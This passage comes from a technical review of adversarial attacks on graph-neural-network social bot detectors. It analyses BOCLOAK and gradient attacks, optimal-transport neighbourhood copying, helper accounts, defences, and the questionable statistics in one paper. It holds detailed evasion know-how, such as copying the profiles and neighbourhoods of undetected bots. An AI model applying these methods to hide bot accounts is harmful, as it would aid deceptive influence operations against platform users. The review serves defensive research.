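| | BOCLOAK | 95.3 → 94.4 | 86.7 → 86.7 |
| BotSim-24 | Nettack | 53.8 → 5.5 | 56.6 → 0.0 |
| | FGA | 52.1 → 5.8 | 55.7 → 0.0 |
| | PR-BCD | 51.3 → 7.3 | 50.6 → 2.0 |
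| | GOttack | 91.5 → 7.1 | 57.2 → 0.0 |
| | Random | – → 3.5 | – → 3.0 |
| | BOCLOAK | 90.2 → 88.7 | 58.2 → 58.2 |

Simple-HGN shows the same pattern, with the four older attacks falling from between 50% and 94% to between 4% and 8%.

The appendix lists a two-layer GCN as the substitute model for the baselines and no substitute for BOCLOAK. The baselines' gradients therefore came from a model other than GAT or BotRGCN, but hiding the detector didn't stop the attacks. Without edge limits, they made BotRGCN misclassify 72% to 84% of the TwiBot-22 bots it had caught. The appendix also describes FGA as approximating the detector itself, which leaves some doubt about which model's gradients it used. Either way, the source of the gradients was the same with and without the edge limits, so the drop in success must come from the limits or from how the experiment enforced them.

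Some of the reported numbers are questionable. With 50 targets, each bot is worth two percentage points, so a run cannot score between 98% and 100%. A mean of 99.34% therefore implies a standard deviation of at least 0.9 points, but the paper's table reports 0.29. BOCLOAK's results against BotRGCN, including the spread, are identical with and without constraints on all three datasets, so they are probably the same runs reported twice. The abstract says that BOCLOAK's success rate is "up to" 80.13% higher, the text says "consistently", and the gaps to the best constrained baseline in the table above range from 56 to 95 points. Even with these problems, a fall from about 40 bots to about five is too large to be noise.

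### Did the baselines search among the permitted edges?

An experimenter can enforce a constraint by discarding forbidden edits after the attack has chosen them, or by restricting the attack to permitted edits from the start. This choice can change the result. For example, suppose a bot with a value of 0.6 follows two accounts and has one follower, all three with values of 0.5. The toy detector that averages followed accounts and followers separately gives the bot a score of 0.533, just above the threshold of 0.5.

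| One edit | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A human with a value of 0.1 follows the bot | 0.467 | human |
| The bot follows that human | 0.489 | human |
| None, because the attack chose the forbidden follower | 0.533 | bot |

Both edits flip the detector's classification, but an unrestricted attack selects the first. If the experimenter then discards it, the attack fails even though a permitted edit would have worked.

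Mukherjee and colleagues write that they ran the baselines' original code and modified only the dataset loaders. They describe no change to the search, and PR-BCD's settings treat the graph as undirected, so its search can't distinguish a follow from a follow-back. This suggests that they used filtering rather than changing the search. Nettack's settings include a rule that stops the attack when no admissible edits remain, which could fit either approach.

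The random baseline is a partial check, because an attack with useful gradients should beat random choice among the permitted edges. Against BotRGCN with one edge, random choice beat all four attacks on Cresci-15 and BotSim-24, though only by a few bots. With five edges, the four attacks reached 21% to 23% on Cresci-15, compared with 12% for random choice. On TwiBot-22, PR-BCD reached 25% and the others 11% to 14%, close to the 11% for random choice. The gradients seem to have helped, but far less than they did without limits.

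Gradient attacks can handle edge limits directly. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs*, multiply the gradient by a mask before each step. For an attack that maximises its loss, the update is

$$P^{(t)} = P^{(t-1)} + \eta\,\nabla_P\mathcal{L}\odot M$$

where $P$ holds the probability of flipping each edge, $\eta$ is the step size, and $M$ is 1 for permitted edges and 0 for forbidden ones. For a bot operator, $M$ would be 1 for the bot's own follows and for follows from other accounts the operator controls. Since forbidden edges never gain any probability, the whole budget goes to permitted ones.

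Earlier work on graphs restricted attackers in similar ways. Zügner and colleagues distinguish a direct attack, which changes the target, from an "influencer" attack, which changes only other nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) limits the candidate edges to nodes the attacker controls and reports that the attack still succeeds. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) forbids direct connections to the target, and its attack still fooled the model, but much less often.

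Attacks on tabular data face similar rules, such as that a total must equal the sum of its parts. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) adds a penalty for rule violations to the loss and fixes the remaining violations by rounding. The similarly titled *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reports that its gradient attack produces valid examples more successfully than other gradient attacks. *CaFA* (2025) also builds the rules into the attack and has a higher success rate among valid examples than ordinary PGD. An attack that ignores the constraints during its search is therefore a weak test of how well gradient attacks can work under them.

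The helper-account attack in *My Brother Helps Me* uses gradients and respects the follow-back constraint. Its clear successes are on the Cresci-15 dataset, but they show that one permitted edge can work when the attacker also uses a substitute model's gradients to design the account at the other end.

### Comparing neighbourhoods with optimal transport

BOCLOAK avoids using gradients from a substitute detector by imitating the neighbourhoods of bots that have already escaped detection. To find suitable bots, it measures how different two neighbourhoods are, even if they contain different numbers of accounts. It does this with optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement of a quantity into another.

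Suppose a bot has neighbours A and B with suspicion values of 0.9 and 0.2, and each carries half of the neighbourhood's weight. A human has neighbours C and D with values of 0.1 and 0.8, and C carries three quarters of the weight. The distance for moving weight between two accounts is the amount moved times the difference between their values. The plan with the smallest total distance is as follows.

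| | To C (0.1) | To D (0.8) | Weight moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (0.9) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| From B (0.2) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Its cost is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.275, which is the distance between the two neighbourhoods. Sending as much of A's weight as possible to C instead would cost 0.575. In general, the distance is

$$D=\min_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j$$

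where $P_{ij}$ is the weight moved from neighbour $i$ to neighbour $j$, $c_{ij}$ is the cost per unit, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the weights of the neighbours on each side.

BOCLOAK adds a term of strength $\varepsilon$ that favours spreading the weight over several pairings, which makes the plan easier to compute. In the example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 raises the cost only to 0.276, while an $\varepsilon$ of 1 raises it to 0.361. Mukherjee and colleagues use 0.2. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 1 cut the flip rate with five edges from 99% to 18% on BotSim-24 but hardly changed it on TwiBot-22.

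### From a missed bot to a few edges

BOCLOAK defines an account's neighbourhood as its direct followers and the accounts it follows. Each neighbour's features include whether it is a bot, how many connections it has, whether it is a follower or a followed account, what it posts and how old it is. Older and better-connected neighbours get more weight. With the paper's settings, a neighbour with 99 connections and an age halfway up the scale would carry about three times the weight of a nearly new account with one connection.

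The cost of moving weight isn't a simple difference, as in the example. A small neural network $h$ converts each neighbour's features into a vector, and the cost is

$$c(z,z')=\big(h(z)-h(z')\big)^\top M\,\big(h(z)-h(z')\big)$$

where $M$ is a learned matrix (unrelated to the mask above). Training adjusts $h$ and $M$ by means of the margin

$$m(v)=d_H(v)-d_B(v)$$

which is the distance from bot $v$ to the nearest human minus its distance to the nearest other bot. Training lowers the margins of bots the detector missed and raises those of bots it caught. It also favours plans that use few pairings and match neighbours of similar age and connectedness.

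The attack then has four steps:

1. List the bots that the detector labels human, have a margin of at most 0.1 and have few enough connections for the budget. The paper calls these "cloaks". A bot at a distance of 0.30 from the nearest human and 0.25 from the nearest bot would pass the margin test.
2. Sample a cloak, favouring those with few connections, and use none more than three times while others remain.
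3. Find the human whose neighbourhood is closest to the cloak's, compute the transport plan between them, and rank the cloak's neighbours by the weight the plan moves from each.
4. Make the target follow the top-ranked accounts that the cloak follows, and give it the cloak's followers except the humans.

BOCLOAK copies bots that have escaped detection because a human's neighbourhood might hide the target without helping it promote anything. If no bots have escaped, it copies a human instead.

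The ranking in step 3 doesn't depend on the transport plan, at least as the appendix prints it, because any plan must move exactly the weight that each neighbour started with. In the example, A and B each send out 0.50 under any plan, regardless of the human's neighbourhood. The ranking therefore returns the neighbours with the largest initial weights, the best-connected and oldest ones. Optimal transport still influences which cloaks qualify. With a budget of one edge, there is nothing to rank, because the cloak has at most one connection.

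### More than one edge changes

BOCLOAK's 86.7% on TwiBot-22 doesn't measure the effect of a single edge alone because, according to the pseudocode, the attack first replaces the target's profile and content features with the cloak's, except time-related ones such as account age. PR-BCD changes only edges, and FGA's settings rule out feature changes. Since profile and text account for most of a GNN detector's accuracy, replacing these features gives BOCLOAK a large advantage over both.

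The attack also removes the target's old connections, but the pseudocode counts only added edges towards the budget. In a case study with a budget of five, a bot lost all five of its connections and gained four new ones, a total of nine edits.

In the original toy example, adding one edge to a human lowers the bot's score from 0.80 to 0.625. If the attacker also deletes the two old neighbours, the score falls to 0.50, which is still classified as a bot. If the attacker then replaces the bot's value of 0.9 with 0.4, the value of a bot the detector missed, the score falls to 0.25. The added edge accounts for only 0.175 of the total drop of 0.55.

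A target with the profile and neighbourhood of an account that the detector labels human is nearly a copy of that account, so it would not be surprising if the detector labelled the target human too. In an extra experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used the same cloak for every target, and the results fit this explanation. Against BotRGCN on BotSim-24, the flip rate was 0% with one edge and 99% with three. If the targets' own characteristics still mattered much, the cloak should have worked for some targets and failed for others.

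With five edges on BotSim-24, BOCLOAK hid 99% of existing bots from BotRGCN but only 47% of newly injected ones. This gap is hard to explain if the attack replaces both the profile and the connections of an existing bot, because the two groups should then evade detection about equally often. Account age may explain part of the gap. The experiments may also not follow the pseudocode exactly, in which case copied profiles could matter less than the pseudocode implies.

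### The detector's verdicts as a substitute for gradients

BOCLOAK's threat model forbids queries, but the method relies on the detector's classifications. Even the learned distance depends on them, because its training requires information about which bots the detector missed. Mukherjee and colleagues removed that part of the training in an ablation test against BotRGCN with five edges.

| Dataset | Full attack | Distance trained without verdicts |
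|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 99.7% | 38.2% |
| TwiBot-22 | 94.0% | 22.5% |
| BotSim-24 | 99.3% | 32.5% |

Removing any other component weakened the attack less. If the weakened attack followed the pseudocode, it still used the detector's verdicts, because it chose its cloaks from bots that the detector had missed. The drop is also evidence that copying an arbitrary missed bot isn't enough, unless too few missed bots passed the margin test once training no longer shaped the margins.

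An attacker needs the verdicts more when the detector is better at catching bots. BotRGCN misses at least 52% of the bots in TwiBot-22 by the earlier estimate, so an exact copy of a randomly chosen bot would pass as human about half the time. On Cresci-15, it misses at most about 6%, so an attacker without verdicts would have trouble finding an undetected bot to copy.

An attack can do without gradients and still depend on information about the model. SepAttack, by Mafi and colleagues, calculates the most damaging change to node features directly:

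$$\Delta X=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{s}{\|s\|}\;w^\top,\qquad s_i=\sqrt{d_i+1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the budget, $d_i$ is the number of connections of node $i$, and $w$ is the feature direction to which the model's combined weights respond most strongly. An attacker who controls only some nodes sets $s_i$ to zero for the rest. The attacker can compute $s$ from the graph alone, but needs the weights of the model or of a good substitute to compute $w$. The attack beat Nettack in every targeted comparison on two citation networks. Randomising either $s$ or $w$ reduced the damage by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features.

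### Followers that an operator cannot command

The edge limits would weaken an attack most if the forbidden edges were also the most useful ones. BotRGCN's higher miss rate for TwiBot-22 bots with human followers suggests this may be the case, and it would explain why attacks that could create such followers did so well. But that correlation doesn't show that the followers themselves misled the detector.

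BOCLOAK's behaviour suggests that human followers aren't indispensable. It gives cloaks with human followers half the usual sampling weight and drops those followers when it copies the neighbourhood. If they had been the main reason the cloak escaped detection, the copy should usually fail.

The attack relies on bot followers. On TwiBot-22, 96% of the sampling weight went to cloaks with at least one bot follower, and most of the weight went to cloaks that follow nobody. An operator would need helper accounts to reproduce such a neighbourhood, and the edge budget doesn't cover creating them or keeping them active.

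A ban on all new human followers is too strict in another respect, since thousands of bots in TwiBot-22 have a human follower. An operator can't choose who will follow a bot or when, so it can't plan these edits, but the bot's neighbourhood can still change gradually as people follow it.

### Connecting a new bot at random

Connecting bots at random shows how often an operator can evade detection with permitted edges alone. In the injection tests, Mukherjee and colleagues added a new bot and connected it either at random or with BOCLOAK, without human follow-backs. The table shows the percentage of new bots that BotRGCN labelled human.

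| Edges (at most) | Cresci-15: random / BOCLOAK | TwiBot-22: random / BOCLOAK | BotSim-24: random / BOCLOAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 / 98 | 13 / 98 | 10 / 15 |
| 3 | 22 / 98 | 25 / 98 | 4 / 32 |
| 5 | 33 / 99 | 37 / 97 | 3 / 47 |
| 20 | 97 / 99 | 97 / 97 | 22 / 67 |

With 20 random edges, nearly every new bot evaded detection on Cresci-15 and TwiBot-22. This required no gradients, substitute model or human followers, so the edge limits don't make evasion impossible on these datasets. They make each edge less effective, but a larger edge budget compensates. On BotSim-24, where accounts have many more connections, random edges rarely helped. BOCLOAK had little advantage there with a single edge, and against Simple-HGN it did worse than random choice, at 12% compared with 24%.

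These rates aren't flip rates, because a new bot has no earlier classification to flip. The tests don't include a version without edges, which would show how many new bots evade detection on their profiles alone. Mukherjee and colleagues compare BOCLOAK only with random connections because, they say, nobody had designed an injection attack for social graphs, although they cite *My Brother Helps Me* elsewhere in the paper.

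### The same edge limits with and without the detector's gradients

An experiment has to hold realistic limits fixed and vary access to the detector to measure how much the missing gradient hinders an attacker under those limits. Hou and colleagues did this on Cora-ML, a citation network with directed links. Their attacker can add links to a target but can't change the target's own outgoing links. A bot operator faces the reverse restriction, being able to add links from the bot but not change the links other accounts make to it.

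They attacked ordinary GNNs, which ignore link direction, and versions that aggregate only over outgoing links. The table gives accuracy in percent under the largest attack budget.

| Model | No attack | Attack computed on a substitute GCN | Attack computed on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GCN, outgoing links only | 86.5 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| APPNP | 90.5 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
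| APPNP, outgoing links only | 85.5 | 85.0 | 11.5 |

The edge limits gave the ordinary GCN almost no protection, because links to the target were enough to mislead it. They seemed to protect the outgoing-only GCN perfectly, but its accuracy fell by 76 points once the attacker had its gradients. On the ordinary GCN, the attack had used 96% of its budget on links to the target, which don't affect the outgoing-only model. With the outgoing-only model's gradients, it used 66% of the budget in the neighbourhoods of the accounts that the target links to, which affected the target indirectly.

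The two obstacles interact. If the edges the attacker can change directly affect the detector's classification, a substitute model is good enough. If they affect it only through other accounts, the attacker has to know which route the detector uses, and a substitute that treats all edges alike will identify the wrong one. Such a route could run through helper accounts that already follow the bot, provided the detector uses at least two rounds of message passing, as BotRGCN does.

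The BOCLOAK experiments include no equivalent comparison for bots. Such a comparison could use a mask to restrict PR-BCD to the edges an attacker can change, and compute the attack once on the GCN substitute and once on BotRGCN itself. The results would show how much of PR-BCD's fall from 76% to 9% on TwiBot-22 comes from the edge limits, how much from the lack of access to the detector, and how much from choosing edges without accounting for those limits.

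## Which defences help, and how far do the experiments reflect real platforms?

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran BOCLOAK against detectors defended by GNNGuard, GRAND or RobustGCN. On Cresci-15 and TwiBot-22, the defences barely reduced the attack's success. On BotSim-24, where bots have many more connections, two of the three helped noticeably.

### GNNGuard, GRAND and RobustGCN

Attacks often connect accounts that have very different features. GNNGuard therefore measures how similar each pair of connected accounts is, removes connections whose similarity is below a threshold and recalculates the weights of the rest.

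GRAND randomly blanks some accounts' features during training and mixes the remaining features across each neighbourhood. It does this several times and trains the model to give similar predictions each time, so that no prediction depends too much on a single neighbour.

RobustGCN represents each account by a mean and a variance for each feature instead of one fixed vector. Features with a high variance get less weight, which should limit the influence of unusual neighbours. (Some papers shorten its name to RGCN, but it isn't the relational network inside BotRGCN.)

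Zhang and Zitnik (2020) tested their defence, GNNGuard, against influencer attacks, which leave the target's own edges unchanged. In one test on Cora, the attack lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%. GNNGuard raised it to 66.5% and RobustGCN to 60.5%. Zhang and Zitnik describe the restored performance as comparable to that on clean graphs, which fits their Citeseer result (73.5%, compared with 71.6% before the attack) much better than their Cora result.

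Mukherjee and colleagues had to adapt these defences to bot detectors. They applied GNNGuard's filter to each type of edge separately, before BotRGCN combines the neighbours. They attached GRAND and RobustGCN to the end of the detector, after BotRGCN has already mixed information from the attacker's edges into the account's vector. The results may therefore underestimate how well these two defences would work if they replaced the detector's own message passing.

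### Results against BOCLOAK

The table shows the percentage of correctly detected bots that BOCLOAK flipped to a human verdict in BotRGCN.

| Dataset | Edges | No defence | GNNGuard | GRAND | RobustGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 1 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| | 5 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| TwiBot-22 | 1 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 85.3 or 87.3 |
| | 5 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 88.3 |
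| BotSim-24 | 1 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| | 5 | 99.3 | 79.2 | 92.3 | 66.2 |

The paper gives two values for RobustGCN on TwiBot-22 with one edge, 87.3% and 85.3%. The second is probably correct, because the 87.3% entry in the main table has the same mean and spread as the appendix's result for three edges. Either way, the differences in this setting are tiny. With 50 targets, the gap between 86.7% and 83.7% is one or two bots.

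RobustGCN appears to stop a third of the bots on BotSim-24 from evading detection when attacks are limited to five edges, but the size of this benefit is uncertain. In the tests without edge limits, BOCLOAK's reported flip rate is 44% against RobustGCN and 89% against GNNGuard. Removing the limits shouldn't weaken an attack, yet it seems to have done so against RobustGCN.

The defences also make the detector perform worse when nobody is attacking. On BotSim-24, they lowered BotRGCN's F1 score from 96% to 90% or 91%. On TwiBot-22, its F1 score fell from 58% to 56% with GRAND, 52% with GNNGuard and 51% with RobustGCN. A platform that used GNNGuard on data like TwiBot-22 would lose six points of F1 to stop a handful of attacks that would otherwise succeed.

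GNNGuard worked much better against the gradient attacks when they could freely rewire the target's edges. With a one-edge budget on TwiBot-22, it reduced the flip rates of Nettack, FGA, PR-BCD and GOttack by 25 to 38 percentage points. These attacks tend to connect a bot to accounts unlike itself, and GNNGuard removes such connections. In its pseudocode, BOCLOAK also replaces the target's profile, so the target may resemble its new neighbours closely enough for GNNGuard to keep the connections.

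All three defences failed even against random edges when there were enough of them. On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN labelled 97% of new bots with 20 random edges as human without a defence, and 95% to 97% with one.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

An attack can fail against a defence only because the attacker didn't know about it. The earlier toy filter drops connections between accounts whose values differ by more than 0.6, so connecting the toy bot to humans at 0.1 doesn't help it, however many there are. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose accounts at 0.3 instead, and five of those lower the bot's score to 0.49. The filter therefore raises the number of edges needed for evasion from three to five, but an experimenter who tried only accounts at 0.1 would conclude that the bot can't be hidden at all.

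Mujkanovic and colleagues reviewed 49 published defences and found that almost none of the papers had used adaptive attacks, which are designed to take the defence into account. Most had computed an attack on an undefended GCN and transferred it to the defended model. The team then designed adaptive attacks on seven popular defences, including GNNGuard, GRAND and RobustGCN.

Defences often contain a step, such as a hard threshold, that blocks or distorts the gradients an attack relies on. The researchers replaced this step with a smooth approximation, or removed it, while computing the attack, then tested the resulting edge changes on the complete defence. For attacks on single nodes, the strongest method was usually brute force, which tries every possible edge change, makes the best one and repeats.

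The defences were compared by the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. Adaptive attacks reduced this measure by 40% on average compared with transferred ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN. GRAND kept some of its advantage in certain settings, but less than originally reported. Designing a first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another.

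These experiments used two citation networks and let the attacker change any edge, so the 40% figure doesn't carry over directly to bot detectors. But the problem can also arise with directed edges and a restricted attacker. The outgoing-only GCN that Hou and colleagues tested withstood transferred edits but not edits computed with its own gradients.

BOCLOAK may adapt to a defence without being redesigned. According to its pseudocode, it copies bots that the detector has missed. If Mukherjee and colleagues identified those bots with the defended detector, every copied bot had already escaped the defence. They didn't adapt the defences to BOCLOAK, for example by looking for accounts that suddenly resemble an existing bot.

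Adversarial training adapts the detector by including attacked accounts in its training data. In the toy example, this might lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45, which would catch the bot with three human connections. A fourth connection would lower the bot's score to 0.40, and it would escape again. The lower threshold would also flag every genuine account with a score between 0.45 and 0.5. Neither Mujkanovic and colleagues nor Mukherjee and colleagues tested adversarial training.

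Robustness tests should also include a simpler alternative, a classifier that ignores the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues stop measuring the damage from attacks on the whole graph once the GNN becomes less accurate than a classifier that uses only node features. Bot detectors reach that point early. In the TwiBot-22 comparison, BotRGCN was only three to four percentage points more accurate than a version without graph layers, so an attack that reduces its accuracy by more than that leaves it worse than the version without them. Editing edges has no effect on a classifier that doesn't use the graph, although a bot can still disguise its profile.

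### Neighbour sampling and dense graphs

Some detectors seem to resist attacks even though they weren't designed to. In the main RoBCTRL experiments, GraphSAGE's performance fell only slightly on the two large graphs. GraphSAGE averages over a random sample of an account's neighbours, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this sampling discarded the attacker's edges.

But sampling discards genuine edges at the same rate as added ones. If an attacker has added three of a bot's five neighbours, 60% of a random sample will be the attacker's, on average. Some samples miss most of the added edges and others contain little else, so the classification becomes less predictable but not necessarily more robust. An account with fewer neighbours than the sample size keeps all of them, which may be why GraphSAGE lost 39 points on the sparse Cresci-15 graph. Its resistance on the large graphs may have another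 cause, such as keeping an account's own features separate from its neighbours'.

A dense graph protects more reliably, because a few new neighbours barely change an average taken over many. The table compares the original toy bot with one that has 30 neighbours whose values average 0.75. Both bots have a value of 0.9 and connect to humans with a value of 0.1.

| Human edges added | Score with 2 neighbours | Score with 30 neighbours |
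|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.498 |

The second bot needs 20 human edges to escape detection instead of three. In general, a bot with $d$ neighbours averaging 0.75 needs more than $1 + 0.625d$ human edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise found that the number of edits needed to misclassify a node usually grows in proportion to the node's number of connections.

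The bot experiments without edge limits fit this pattern. With one edge, the four older attacks flipped BotRGCN's predictions for nearly all targets on Cresci-15 but only about half on BotSim-24, where bots are best connected. With five edges, they flipped 92% to 98% on BotSim-24.

Having many connections makes a bot's verdict harder to change only while those connections remain. If the bot with 30 neighbours dropped them all and connected to three humans, its score would be 0.30. BOCLOAK also removes old connections, and it flipped BotRGCN's verdict on 99% of targets on BotSim-24 with five added edges. A newly created bot has no old connections to protect its verdict. If a detector averages followers separately from followed accounts, a second follower can still easily influence the verdict on a bot that follows 30 accounts but has only one follower.

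A detector can also replace the mean with a more robust average. Soft-Median-GDC, which Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested, uses an approximation of the median. If the toy detector used a median and all 30 neighbours had a value of 0.75, the attacker would need 31 human edges instead of 20. Three edges would still be enough for the bot with two neighbours, so robust averages help least for sparsely connected bots, which are already the easiest to hide. In the adaptive tests, Soft-Median-GDC kept some of its advantage in certain settings.

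### Certified bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that a detector is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate guarantees that no permitted change within a given budget can alter the detector's classification. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain that certificates usually give a lower bound on robustness and attacks an upper bound. If a certificate covers one edit and the best known attack needs five, the smallest successful attack could need from two to five edits.

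If no account has a value below 0.1, two edge edits can lower the toy bot's score no further than 0.52, so its verdict is certified against two edits. Three added edges are known to flip it, so under this assumption the smallest successful attack takes exactly three edits.

The guarantee holds only for the kinds of change it covers. If the bot also replaces its profile and its own value falls from 0.9 to 0.4, connecting to two humans gives a score of 0.42, and the bot escapes detection even though the certificate for two edge edits was correct. A certificate that covered only edges would therefore give no guarantee against BOCLOAK as its pseudocode describes it.

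Limits on the attacker can make a certificate much stronger. In the toy detector with separate averages for followers and followed accounts, a bot that could only add follows never got its score below 0.6. A certificate restricted to those edits would hold however many follows the bot added. General certificates that allow every edge to change would not provide this guarantee, so a bot detector needs one that includes the follow-back constraint.

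### Finding suspicious edges and groups

A platform can also look for traces of an attack. EDoG, by Xu and colleagues, scores how suspicious each edge is. It trains a model of normal connections on small samples of the graph, which are unlikely to contain malicious edges if the attacker has added only a few. For example, if 5 of 10,000 edges are malicious, a random sample of 100 edges has at most a 5% chance of containing one. This no longer works when the attacker adds many edges, but the target then tends to look like an outlier, so a second component searches for outliers.

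EDoG, a method for detecting malicious edges, had an AUC above 0.8 on citation networks, a company's private transaction graph and synthetic graphs, without information about the type of attack. This means it ranked a random malicious edge as more suspicious than a random genuine one more than 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues report that an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of EDoG rarely succeeded.

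An AUC of 0.8 may not be enough on a large platform, where malicious edges are rare. At one threshold, a detector with that AUC might catch 70% of malicious edges and wrongly flag 25% of genuine ones. If 0.1% of TwiBot-22's 3.7 million follows were malicious, it would flag about 2,600 malicious follows and 924,000 genuine ones. The scores could still help staff decide which accounts to inspect first.

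Groups of accounts may be easier to catch than single edges. An operator who copies one successful bot many times creates accounts with similar profiles and neighbours, so BOCLOAK limits how often it copies each bot. But it still relies mostly on bot followers, and helper accounts that follow several hidden bots would connect those bots to one another.

Bot operators can also adapt to group detection. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe fake accounts that don't connect to each other, to avoid forming a dense cluster. GenBot's evolved accounts escaped a detector that looked for shared sequences of activity, but they became too random in the process. Combining several group signals makes it harder for operators to suppress one without creating another.

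### Keeping the detector secret and limiting feedback

Keeping a detector's architecture secret gives little protection if attacks computed on a different model still work. MonTi's attacks on fraud detectors often worked even when they were computed on an ordinary GCN instead of the target model.

Keeping a defence secret can still help for a while. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that an attack designed for the specific model was the most effective in 15 of 16 cases, so an attacker who doesn't know about a filter is usually worse off. But they also found that attacks designed for other models, especially ProGNN, worked well against many of the defences. A platform that depends on secrecy can't know how long the secret will last, and the defence may be easy to break once somebody guesses how it works.

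Hiding the detector's verdicts from attackers could help more than any of the three defences. BOCLOAK's flip rate on TwiBot-22 fell to 22.5% in an ablation test that trained its distance without those verdicts, but only to 88.3% under the best defence. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of secrecy, because an attacker could use a substitute model's verdicts instead.

A platform can't completely hide its detector's verdicts, since a bot's operator notices when the account disappears. It could delay suspensions by a random period or suspend accounts in batches, which would make it harder to tell which change led to detection but would also give harmful bots more time to operate. Monitoring accounts for repeated following and unfollowing could help against attacks that send many queries. None of these measures would stop a query-free attack such as RoBCTRL or the helper account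 in *My Brother Helps Me*.

### From public datasets to real platforms

Mukherjee and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *My Brother Helps Me* all tested attacks on detectors that the researchers had trained on public datasets, so their flip rates and accuracy losses do not estimate how often an attack would succeed on X or any other platform.

The datasets are one reason for caution in applying these results to real platforms. Cresci-15 contains bots from more than a decade ago, and TwiBot-22 predates the spread of bots that run on large language models. Researchers could also collect only the accounts that the platform hadn't yet removed. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a figure of 1.3 billion fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2021, so the bots in a public dataset may be an unusual minority that earlier checks missed. They also point out that labelled accounts are often far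 apart in the collected graph, which lacks many of the connections available to a platform.

A static dataset contains one snapshot of the graph, so a detector can't compare an account's connections before and after an attack. The bot in the BOCLOAK case study was more than five years old when the attack replaced all its connections. A platform could notice such a sudden change even if the new neighbourhood looked normal. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in that they keep the accounts' features fixed, although real users keep posting. They say the data needed to model these changes isn't available yet.

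Platforms also have information that outsiders don't. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan mention IP addresses, which can expose a group of fake accounts at registration, and the share of connection requests that other users accept. The acceptance rate is especially relevant to attacks on the graph. A bot that sends a hundred requests and gets three acceptances adds only three edges to a friendship graph, but the platform also has a record of the 97 requests that weren't accepted. Device, payment and behavioural data could provide further evidence that editing edges would not change.

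These checks affect helper accounts as well as the bot that the helpers are supposed to hide. Suppose they remove 40% of an operator's accounts, independently of one another. A bot and the three helpers it needs would then all survive only 13% of the time ($0.6^4$), even if the attack on the GNN always worked. The removals probably wouldn't be independent, though. Accounts that share a device or an IP address might all disappear together, while a careful operator might lose none.

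Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan expect generative AI to make fake profiles and posts more convincing, which would leave detectors more dependent on connections. BotSim-24 is the only one of the BOCLOAK datasets with bots that use generative AI, and those bots are simulated. BotRGCN reaches an F1 score of 96% on it after training on other bots from the same simulation. That result doesn't show how well a detector trained on older bots would recognise new ones, and models trained on one bot dataset often do poorly on another.

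A platform could settle many of these questions without releasing any bots. It could copy its current graph, make only the edits a bot operator could make, and run its actual detector and other checks on the result. To measure the value of feedback, it could repeat the test with immediate verdicts, with delayed suspensions and with no feedback. These tests would measure the flip rate for the whole system and the number of genuine users it wrongly flags.
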